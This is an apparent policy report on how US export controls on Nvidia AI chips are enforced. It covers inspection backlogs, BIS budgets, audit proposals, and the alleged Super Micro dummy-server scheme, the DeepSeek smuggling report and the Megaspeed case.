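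The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found similar problems with checks in China and Hong Kong. Of the 642 post-shipment verifications selected between fiscal 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in BIS's case database. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not rated them and sent them to a supervisor on time, and half had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit. One supervisor partly blamed the database, which cannot flag overdue checks, so staff have to look through the records one by one. BIS accepted the recommendation to monitor checks from approval to closure.

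Poor records especially weaken checks for ghost data centres, because a second visit is most useful when the officer can compare it with the first. If an officer photographed 20 serial numbers in March, a colleague could ask to see the same 20 machines in September. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 of the Russia checks and found that the database lacked supporting documents for 111. Specialists later supplied more papers for 79, often from separate files, but for seven checks they could find nothing, not even the trip report.

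The inspector general also recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush their visits. That is a reasonable worry about a quota, but BIS already sets a target for checks in its annual performance plan. Neither BIS nor Congress can say how many officers are enough without an estimate of how many visits would make diversion risky for those attempting it.

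Investigations can also stall for other reasons. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the department's investigators abruptly stopped investigating Megaspeed in late 2025, after months of work. Nvidia's general counsel had emailed them for information and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had permitted him to contact them. The use of their superior's name alarmed the investigators, although it is not unusual for them to talk to a company whose products are involved. According to current and former officials and others familiar with the events, the department passed the case to the Justice Department to protect it from any suggestion of influence. People familiar with the matter said that a criminal inquiry was under way.

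CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports similar complaints from former officials, who allege that the department under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick failed to act on evidence of smuggling. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* added a source's claim that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI. If these allegations are right, some cases would have failed even with more inspectors.

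### BIS's staff and budget

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it has too few people. Its agents each had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). BIS asked Congress for $303 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million in fiscal 2024. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that the money would let BIS go from 12 to 30 export control officers abroad. Congress gave it $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026).

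BIS asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, almost twice as much. The agency's plans for the money include 290 more enforcement agents in the United States and 40 more export control officers abroad (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

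| | Fiscal 2024, enacted | Fiscal 2026, requested | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS in total | $191 million | $303 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $86 million | $192 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | about 12 | 30 | 25 | 65 |

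The 25 officials abroad in 2026 are already about twice as many as in 2025. Kessler did not say in the testimony where they are posted, so it is unclear whether Southeast Asia gained any. If 65 officials each made 136 checks a year, BIS would make about 8,800, nearly six times as many as in 2022 and 2023. The actual number would probably be lower, because new officers take time to train and some officials may have other duties.

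Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by the summer of 2026. Avellar and Grunewald believe that even the full $450 million would not give BIS enough resources for its task.

Lutnick argued to House appropriators that new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than its budget for 2026. But the totals depend on a few large settlements, including one for $252 million with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials. Unlike an established American company, a shell company in Kuala Lumpur probably cannot pay such a sum, so checks on ghost data centres may cost much more than they bring in.

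### What sellers can inspect

A seller can hold back the next shipment, which gives it leverage that BIS mostly lacks. A customer may ignore an American official but still want the rest of its order.

The seller can use this leverage to hold the first shipment until someone has visited the site. It can also send engineers to install the servers, or at least to see them running, and later send an auditor to check whether they are still there. An installation visit is better evidence than a signed delivery note because the engineer sees the servers running in the declared building. After that visit, however, the seller knows no more than BIS does about where the servers go.

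An inspector needs to know what should be in the building. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the data centre provide an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs before the inspector arrives. The operator should also name the people who will accompany the inspector. A contractor who gets all this only from the customer may confirm only that the customer's records agree with one another. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to such audits and advises auditors to consider what motive each source of information has to mislead them.

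Nvidia often does not deal directly with the final user, so to check a data centre it needs the name and address from a company further down the supply chain. But it has more influence than anyone else in that chain, because a server maker that lost its supply of Nvidia chips would have few AI servers to sell.

Pressure on Nvidia to use that influence grew in 2026. On 1 July, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia was strengthening its controls after the investigations at Super Micro. Three months later, Dent (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* that US officials had reportedly pointed out gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Neither report establishes that Nvidia broke the law.

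Nvidia had earlier dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. That position is no longer tenable after Alan Hao Hsu's guilty plea.

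### Whether sellers can police their own sales

The basic objection to private checks is that the seller profits from the sale it is supposed to question. A sales manager may lose a bonus by holding up an order, and a rival may take the customer. FDD calls the alleged Super Micro scheme a clear failure of industry self-policing and wants stronger due diligence laws and more money for BIS. The case is extreme because the people charged are connected to the manufacturer itself. A more common danger may be an honest employee who accepts a weak answer because everyone in the office wants the sale to go through.

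Those who favour leaving checks to sellers can reply that sellers know their customers best. An engineer who spends a week helping to plan a data centre will know more about it than an officer who visits for an afternoon. Sellers also face heavy penalties. Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. If a company knowingly sells $100 million worth of servers for diversion and makes a profit of $10 million, the maximum fine is $200 million. The sale loses money on average if the chance of that fine is more than 5 per cent. With a profit of $70 million, which is closer to Nvidia's gross margin on its chips, the chance would have to be more than 35 per cent.

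This calculation applies only to a seller that knows about the diversion. One that asks too few questions runs a much smaller risk, because BIS has to prove that the seller had the required knowledge. The large settlements that Kessler described to Congress concerned chip-making equipment, design software, micro-electronics and automotive software. For AI servers, he cited the indictment of three individuals, not a fine on a seller. Penalties will probably deter companies from open complicity, but they give companies less reason to pay for a second visit to a customer who seems satisfactory.

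Research on clothing factories suggests that a company's own inspectors may be better than hired ones. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways of finding auditors for a global clothing brand. The brand's in-house auditors did higher-quality work and recorded more violations. But a clothing brand audits its suppliers to protect its reputation, and can switch to another factory if it finds abuses. A chip seller audits its own customers, so it loses revenue when it finds a violation. The study gives reason not to assume that outside auditors are stricter, but it does not show that Nvidia or Super Micro would be strict with their own buyers.

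### Independent auditors accredited by BIS

Grunewald proposes that BIS should require importers of certain goods to hire an accredited audit firm. The firm would submit an audit plan for BIS to approve, make random visits to the sites, count the servers and examine a few of them closely. If it found evidence of a violation, it would have to tell BIS. BIS could penalise any firm that failed to carry out its plan. No such accreditation system exists yet, but it would be open to accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialist businesses.

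BIS could make an audit a condition of individual licences, which now seems easier because sales to much of Southeast Asia need a licence. Or it could create a licence exception that would let a company buy chips without applying for a licence if it hired an approved auditor. An exception would mean less work for BIS and honest buyers, but it would also remove the government's review of the buyer before the sale. The government would then rely on the auditor to find any problems afterwards.

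The importer would pay for the inspections. Grunewald puts the cost at about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or roughly 0.005 per cent of their purchase price. That is just under $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that might involve flights and a day of testing hardware. But even ten times that cost would add only about $25 a year to a $50,000 chip. The programme would need between 6 and 14 full-time staff at BIS, compared with the 370 extra enforcement positions in the 2027 budget request. The number of auditors could grow with the market, without a new appropriation each time chip sales doubled.

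The proposal's greatest weakness is that the inspected company would choose and pay its inspector. An auditor who reports a client to BIS will lose that client and perhaps others, while one known for short visits may gain some. BIS could detect lax inspections only by repeating some of the visits itself. It could reduce the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors to importers and paying them from a common fund, but the proposal relies on audit firms competing for customers to bring down costs. Accrediting manufacturers as auditors would worsen the conflict of interest if a server maker could then certify its own sales.

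The same tricks that fool government officers could also fool auditors. Like BIS, a private firm has no right to enter a foreign building without the owner's consent, although a licence can require the buyer to consent. Some host governments may object to companies gathering information on their territory for an American agency. An auditor hired to inspect one address may have no reason to look at the warehouse next door. Avellar and Grunewald draw a similar lesson from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that monitors nuclear material, relied heavily on inspecting facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to consider wider information about each country.

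An audit condition would need clear wording and agreement between the agencies that review licences. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has recommended that BIS agree on written guidance on licence conditions with the State, Defense and Energy departments. In December 2025 the Commerce Department told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to the report's recommendations.

The proposal is still attractive for large data centres in a few high-risk countries, where each visit covers many chips. BIS could start there and have its own officers repeat a random sample of the audits. If the officers kept finding problems that the private auditors had missed, BIS would know within a year or two that the system was not working.

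### What records a data centre must keep

An auditor or BIS officer needs a list to check the servers in a building against. The inventory logs and half-yearly reports that BIS requires from operators in its Data Center Validated End User programme provide one. In return, these operators can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS vets operators before approving them, arranges visits to their sites and can revoke approval.

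An ordinary buyer has fewer duties. It must keep documents about the transaction, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, generally for five years. These might show that a company in Johor bought 500 servers in 2025, but they do not have to show how many were still there in 2026. BIS's own export records have the same limitation. An inspector can still catch a crude fraud without a log. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a building that could not hold the declared number of chips is suspicious even without serial numbers.

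They suggest that BIS could extend the inventory requirement to other buyers. A dishonest operator would then have to lie in writing every six months, and BIS could check the reports for serial numbers listed at two sites or servers that disappear between reports. Reporting should be little extra work for an honest data centre, since it needs to know which machines it has in order to maintain them. The reports would be most useful if BIS received them before an unannounced visit, because the operator would already have committed to a list.

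The logs alone are only another statement by the buyer. An operator could ship a server to China the day after filing a report and list it again six months later.

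## The Super Micro case: replica servers shown to inspectors

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a small group got round almost every check described so far. They allegedly had compliance holds lifted, supplied false leases and arranged a lenient auditor. They also allegedly filled warehouses with dummy servers twice in 2025, for an audit by Super Micro in August and for a BIS inspection in December. Of the three men charged in March 2026, one has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one has not appeared in court.

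Most of the detail comes from the indictment. Prosecutors filed it in the Southern District of New York on 17 March 2026 and it became public two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the same accusations and adds photographs of the replicas. No jury has tested this evidence.

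### The defendants and Company-1's purchases

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the most senior defendant, founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang, now its chief executive, and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. He left in 2018 after an accounting scandal, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to Gerut's *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest* (2026). At the time of his arrest he was also senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, although the company's statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), calls him a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

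Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to place the orders, while working with brokers who had customers in China. If that is right, people inside Super Micro were directing the purchases of a company that, on paper, was an ordinary customer buying servers for itself. Know-your-customer checks are designed for sales staff who want to know the truth about a customer, or at least do not know it already. The alleged deception was aimed at Super Micro's compliance staff and anyone else there who had to approve the orders.

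In 2024 and 2025, Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report on Sun's plea published by AsiaOne, dates the start of the alleged conspiracy to about October 2023, the month BIS issued its tightened rules.

By the middle of 2024, Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer, accounting for $99.7 million of its revenue. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* gives this figure for one quarter, while Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, gives it for the whole fiscal year. Even at $99.7 million a quarter, Company-1 would have spent only about $800 million over the two years, so its orders must have grown very fast to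 reach $2.5 billion. Such growth is one of BIS's red flags.

The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, though headlines often describe all of it as smuggled. The only specific figure for diversion is at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. It covers only machines assembled in the United States, so the total for those weeks could be higher. Company-1's purchases averaged about $24 million a week over two years. In those three weeks or so, its servers were allegedly leaving for China at about seven times that rate.

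The likely reason for the rush was the Diffusion Rule, which Liaw allegedly expected to apply from 13 May. After that date, BIS would have been able to examine Company-1 before each sale. Gerut reports that in January 2025 Liaw texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he allegedly promised to ship "all your 512 x B200", which would be 64 eight-chip servers, by February.

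These messages do not prove much by themselves, because an honest customer also had good reason to stock up before the rule took effect. Other messages are more direct evidence of what Liaw knew. In March 2025, the executive allegedly sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured the executive and kept asking about orders. In August, a broker sent him a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and he allegedly replied with a row of sobbing emojis. The most damaging claim is that the defendants and Company-1 discussed where in China to send the servers. If prosecutors can show that Liaw took part in those conversations, he could hardly argue that he believed Company-1 was the end user.

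Prosecutors have not charged Company-1, and the March indictment does not name it. Bloomberg has identified it as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and reported that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of the customers for the servers. The report has met with denials, and prosecutors have charged neither OBON nor Alibaba. If Bloomberg is right about OBON, the sales would not ordinarily have needed a licence, because the requirement for Thailand came only in November 2026.

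### Holds, false leases and a "friendly" auditor

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds removed. According to the indictment passage quoted by CRN, when staff asked about Company-1, the defendants allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to exchange draft replies containing false information about its sales and operations. They also allegedly pressured some compliance staff to authorise shipments.

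A compliance hold is of little use if the people who want the sale can get it lifted. Liaw was a founder and a director, so a compliance officer who kept refusing him might reasonably have feared for their job. The public accounts don't make clear whether the staff who released the shipments believed the false answers or gave in to pressure. Better evidence would help an officer who has been misled, but one under pressure needs someone to appeal to, such as an independent director who must approve lifting any hold on a large customer.

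Super Micro's structure after the arrests only partly provided this. In May 2026 the new chief compliance officer, DeAnna Luna, reported to the general counsel, who reported to Liang, the chief executive, according to Gerut's *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (2026). The company said that the results of its investigations would go straight to the independent directors, but Liang would apparently still settle an ordinary dispute over a hold.

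Compliance staff also needed to know whether Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for so many machines. Chang, a manager at Super Micro, allegedly helped to produce false lease agreements suggesting that it did. Because he was allegedly involved in the forgery, staff could only check the leases reliably by contacting the supposed landlords. At the earlier estimate of 60 to 110 megawatts for all of Company-1's purchases, the leases would have had to cover one very large data centre or several smaller ones, few enough for someone at Super Micro to telephone the operators in an afternoon.

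The compliance team began its first audit of Company-1 in late 2024. Super Micro's outside auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned that October, saying it could no longer rely on the company's management, and the Justice Department had opened an inquiry into the company's accounting. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to do the inspection. None of the accounts explains what made the auditor friendly. The auditor may have been in on the scheme, or may just have been known for asking few questions.

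This trick was simpler than those that followed, but it may have been the most valuable. The audit came several months before the alleged surge of shipments in April and May 2025, so an auditor who found that the earlier servers were gone could have prevented at least $510 million worth of diversion. A company can guard against the trick by having someone outside the sales organisation choose the auditor and keep the name from the regional office until the visit. This wouldn't have required new technology or help from BIS.

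### The August 2025 audit

Super Micro arranged a second, more rigorous audit for August 2025. The defendants allegedly had dummy servers set up in warehouses that Company-1 was using, because the real servers were already in China. The real servers had allegedly left in unmarked boxes, and the dummies were in Super Micro's own boxes.

Staging the warehouses took many workers. Sun allegedly said he would need about 100, including forklift operators, plus meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between their hotel and the warehouse. This would have cost very little compared with the value of the servers. But an operation of this size is harder to keep secret than a forged lease, because any of the workers might have wondered why they were arranging machines that did not work.

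Afterwards, Sun allegedly texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!", and he placed new orders within days. Gerut refers to hundreds of dummy servers at this audit, while the U.S. Department of Justice refers to thousands over the whole scheme. If all 2,107 units were replicas, the department's figure fits better.

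The count should have raised a question even if every server had been genuine. At the $227,000 per server used earlier, 2,107 servers would be worth about $480 million, and at $400,000 they would be worth about $840 million. Company-1's purchases over the two years came to between three and five times as much. Some may have come after August, and the audit may have covered only certain orders. But to find out whether Company-1 still had everything it had bought, an auditor would have needed to compare the count with the full sales record and ask about any servers not counted.

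It was also odd that the servers were in warehouses, because Company-1 had supposedly bought them to use and the leases supposedly showed that it had data centres ready. AI servers are expensive and soon outdated, so a genuine operator loses money every week they stay in boxes. By the earlier estimate for whole servers, running 2,107 of them would take about 21 megawatts, far more power than an ordinary warehouse uses. A short delay before installation would be normal, but an auditor who found the servers in storage had confirmed at most that they had been delivered, not that they were in use.

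It is doubtful that one of the compliance auditors inspected the replicas closely, or even saw them in person. According to CNN's account of the indictment, carried by the broadcaster KEYT, this auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense instead of carrying out the audit. Sun allegedly gave the auditor photographs and videos of the staged servers. It is unclear from the accounts whether any other auditor went inside the warehouses.

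The August audit may not show that dummy servers can fool an inspector, though press reports tend to treat it as proof. If the only auditor was somewhere else, the replicas just had to look convincing in photographs that Sun took himself, and almost any box with the right label might have been good enough. The audit would then have failed because Super Micro let a customer entertain its auditor and accepted the customer's photographs as evidence. A rule that auditors must take their own photographs and pay for their own meals and transport would address both problems.

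### The December 2025 inspection

BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification in December 2025. This was the first check in the case by someone who did not work for Super Micro. The defendants could not choose the inspector, but they allegedly knew about the visit early enough to prepare for it.

Sun and another broker, whom prosecutors call Broker-1, allegedly reused some of the replicas from August. At a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, they unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro boxes. They allegedly changed the labels on both the boxes and the dummy servers inside, so an officer who opened a box and compared the machine's number with the one on the shipping papers might have found that they matched.

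The replicas may have been relabelled because BIS had asked about different servers from the ones on Super Micro's August list. If so, BIS and Super Micro could have caught the reuse by comparing photographs, since the same dented replica would have appeared under one serial number in August and another in December. But sellers do not routinely give their audit photographs to BIS, and the best photographs from August were allegedly Sun's.

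During the inspection, Sun allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions about the servers. The alleged lie gave him a plausible reason to be there and concealed his connection to Super Micro. If Company-1 had been required to name its representatives before the visit, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend, the officer could have asked the law firm about "Michael" beforehand.

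No public record shows what the officer noticed. The Justice Department describes the replicas as part of an "attempt to pass" the inspection, which leaves open whether the attempt succeeded, and BIS has not released the officer's trip report or rating. The officer may have believed "Michael", or may have seen at once that something was wrong. Investigators may also have already suspected Company-1 and let the visit go ahead to see what its people would do.

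Neither inspection in 2025 shows that a replica fooled an attentive inspector at close range. The auditor was allegedly absent for at least part of the August audit, and the outcome of the December inspection is unknown. The case is therefore better evidence that people expected replicas to work than that the replicas worked. Dummy servers may well fool an officer who only counts boxes and reads stickers, which would explain why anyone would bother to make them.

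### What investigators knew and when

Neither the Justice Department nor press accounts of the indictment explain what first made the government suspicious. An analyst searching shipping records could have noticed Company-1's purchases just because they were large and growing. Or someone at Super Micro or Company-1 may have reported the scheme, since the compliance staff had questions and many people had seen the warehouses. No public evidence supports either explanation.

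The Singapore fraud case had also drawn attention to Super Micro's customers by then. The Justice Department's existing inquiry into the company was about accounting, and no report connects it to the discovery of the alleged diversion.

The clearest evidence was surveillance footage of Sun and Broker-1 preparing the replicas before the December inspection. The department published two stills from it with both people circled. Without the footage, prosecutors might have had trouble proving who changed the labels, because the replicas alone would show only that someone had.

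The department has not disclosed who owned the cameras, or whether agents watched the footage live or found it later, so it is unclear how much credit the inspection deserves. If agents had the footage before the officer arrived, the officer already knew the servers were fake, and the visit mainly gave Sun an opportunity to lie to a federal official. If they obtained it afterwards, something about the visit may have led them to ask for it. Either way, a warehouse camera recorded what an officer on a scheduled visit could not see. BIS could ask other operators for several weeks of camera recordings along with their inventory. A dishonest operator could refuse or edit the recordings, but a gap just before an inspection would be suspicious.

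Prosecutors can also use messages from encrypted apps to connect people who were never in the warehouse to what happened there. For example, the alleged texts about the audit are important evidence against Liaw, who does not appear in the published stills. How investigators obtained the messages is not public.

At least $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China by mid-May 2025, seven months before the BIS officer visited and ten months before the arrests. Investigators stopped the alleged scheme, but there is no report that anyone has recovered the servers. After the indictment, an Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that enforcement mechanisms against diversion were "rigorous and effective", but the delays in this case do not support such confidence.

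### Super Micro's account and its directors' investigation

Super Micro maintains that it was a victim. On the day the charges became public, it said the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it had a "robust compliance program". It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its contract with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day, and the company made Luna its acting chief compliance officer. Its shares fell about 30 per cent that day, which should give the directors of other server makers a reason to take compliance seriously even if BIS never fines Super Micro.

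Two independent directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu (no relation to Sara Liu), led an investigation with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. The general counsel began an internal review of the company's trade compliance. In May, before either inquiry had finished, a Fortune headline quoted Liang as insisting that "no one" beyond the indicted employees had been involved.

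On 20 August the company announced that the directors' investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the alleged scheme, as Gerut (2026) reported for Fortune. The finding favours Liang, but it is narrower than his statement in May. It does not cover Liaw and Chang, who were no longer managers, or junior staff such as the "friendly" auditor. It also does not settle whether senior managers should have noticed. The customer ranked eleventh, its orders were growing quickly, and the compliance team had stopped its shipments, so they had reason to ask about it.

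David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates not involved in the case, told Gerut that there had "obviously" been serious compliance failures and that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. This is slightly unfair to the compliance staff on the prosecutors' account, in which the failure was mostly in how Super Micro handled its employees' suspicions. The compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 and stopped its shipments, but the people above and around them allegedly got the shipments moving again.

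The directors also had to deal with an earlier investigation, which one director, Susie Giordano, had carried out with another law firm in 2024 after Ernst & Young resigned. She reviewed 11 export transactions and saw no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls or knew that products might be diverted. By then, Company-1 was already a large customer, and the alleged conspiracy had been going on since about October 2023.

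Giordano may have been careful in reaching her conclusion. Ernst & Young had raised those particular transactions, and when Super Micro described the review to investors, it mentioned Russia but not China. A review of 11 sales can establish whether those sales were lawful, but is a poor way to find fraud elsewhere in the business. Her committee also looked at the rehiring of employees who, like Liaw, had left in 2018. It recommended that the company appoint a chief compliance officer, among other changes.

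Super Micro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. According to BIS, it sent servers and parts there six times between 2001 and 2003 through a distributor in Dubai. It paid a total of about $455,000 to three government departments and set up an export control programme. Prosecutors did not charge any of the founders. Gerut sees the same pattern in both cases, with a legal sale to a nearby country hiding the real buyer. However, the Iran case involved far less money, and there is no suggestion that anyone staged a false inspection. The government's sentencing memo described the fines as enough to deter other companies, which now seems doubtful.

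Super Micro itself could still face charges. In June 2026 Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed documents from the company. A subpoena is not an accusation, and Super Micro says it is cooperating. On 8 December the company repeated that it no longer had ties to the three men indicted in March, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026).

### The pleas and the coming trial

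The March indictment charged each man with three counts. Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiracy to smuggle goods and conspiracy to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Sun also pleaded not guilty at that hearing and that Liaw was free on a $5 million bond.

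Sun changed his plea to guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, admitting the three original conspiracies and a fourth, to obstruct justice. The obstruction count might concern the December inspection, but the reports of his plea do not connect it to a particular act. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). He could testify against Liaw before then, although neither Constantin nor Reuters reports that he has agreed to.

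Judge Edgardo Ramos had set the trial for 2 November 2026. The court delayed it until March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer argued that Super Micro's response to the subpoena could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The date may move again because prosecutors have added another defendant, as announced on 8 December in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). As of October, Chang had not appeared in court.

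Sun's guilty plea establishes that he conspired with at least one other person to send controlled servers to China without a licence, to smuggle them out of the United States, to defraud the government and to obstruct justice. He did not necessarily admit every detail in the indictment. Reports of the plea do not mention whether he admitted to the number of replicas or to calling himself "Michael". His part in preparing for the December inspection is still the best supported of the detailed allegations, because prosecutors have him on camera and he has pleaded guilty to the conspiracies it allegedly served.

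The evidence about the August audit is weaker. Prosecutors have published photographs of dummy servers from one of the warehouses, but the claims about the absent auditor and the 2,107 units depend on messages and testimony that the defence has not yet been able to challenge before a jury.

An American jury may not treat one person's guilty plea as evidence that someone else took part, so the plea proves nothing against Liaw or Chang. Prosecutors will have to prove separately that Liaw joined the conspiracy. So far they have only alleged that he and Chang directed Company-1's orders and had the compliance holds removed, that Chang arranged the false leases and the "friendly" auditor, and that Liaw knew the servers were going to China.

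## Working data centres that pass inspection: the DeepSeek report and Megaspeed

An accurate server count can still mislead, even when none of the servers are dummies. An inspector might count 500 running servers in a hall in Johor, but those servers could be in China six months later, the buyer could own another 2,000 that nobody mentioned, or all 500 could stay in Johor and work full time for a company in Shenzhen.

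The evidence that hardware has left a working data centre after an inspection comes mainly from one press report about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Megaspeed case mainly concerns incomplete inspections and undisclosed customers. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and is now under criminal investigation in the United States.

### The report on DeepSeek

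In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, which US rules barred from China. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200. According to six people with knowledge of the matter, smugglers had the chips sent to data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them, then took the servers apart and brought the equipment into China in pieces.

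The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarises the report more fully. The first stop was allegedly a Southeast Asian data centre, where staff from Nvidia or a partner company set up the machines and checked that they worked. After that check, dealers allegedly took the machines apart, misled customs officers about the parts and put everything back together in China. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) does not name the countries and says companies that develop server equipment carried out the inspection. In both accounts, private companies, rather than BIS, did the inspecting. If the sources are right, the scheme passed one of the better checks a seller can make, because engineers saw the real servers running in the declared building.

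The dealers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport and maintain. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in liquid-cooled racks of 72, which weigh over a tonne and need special plumbing. DeepSeek had reason to want Blackwell chips. The Decoder notes that they have circuits that speed up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to cut running costs, and that the company had reportedly struggled with Huawei's chips.

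Installing servers only to remove them later would cost little compared with the hardware. An order of 4,000 chips would fill 500 servers. At the illustrative $400,000 and 14 kilowatts per server used earlier, they would cost $200 million and draw 7 megawatts. If a landlord charges $200 a month per kilowatt, three months in a real data centre would cost $4.2 million, or about 2 per cent of the price of the servers.

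### Nvidia's denial and later evidence

Nvidia said it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and its partners, then taken apart, smuggled and rebuilt elsewhere. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia*.

Nvidia's denial covers only what it had seen or heard, and a company that tests servers once and leaves would not normally see them being removed. The denial is also limited to data centres built to deceive, whereas a smuggler could rent space in an existing one. Nvidia had a commercial interest in playing down the story, but nobody has shown that it knew of such a scheme.

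In February 2026 a senior US official, whom Reuters did not name, supported part of the report, saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The official would not say how the company had got them. The statement makes it more likely that DeepSeek had the chips, but the company could have got them another way, such as from a seller who used false papers and no data centre.

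Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further than his company's earlier statements when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said with regret that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). He was talking about smuggling in general, not about DeepSeek.

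The story of the dismantled data centres therefore still depends on The Information's six unnamed sources. It is plausible, and six sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but it is unclear how many of them saw the servers themselves. The landlords could best confirm or refute it, because they would see empty racks and a sudden fall in electricity use if a tenant installed 500 servers and removed them within months.

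### Megaspeed's purchases and backers

Megaspeed, which split off from the Chinese games company 7Road in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS still lists "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

The new company grew quickly. Bloomberg used customs records to trace at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 GPUs, to the company's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Dubitsky (2026) relays these figures in *Nvidia*, a blog post that calls for Huang's removal. If each GPU used as much power as one in an H100 server, that many would need roughly 170 megawatts.

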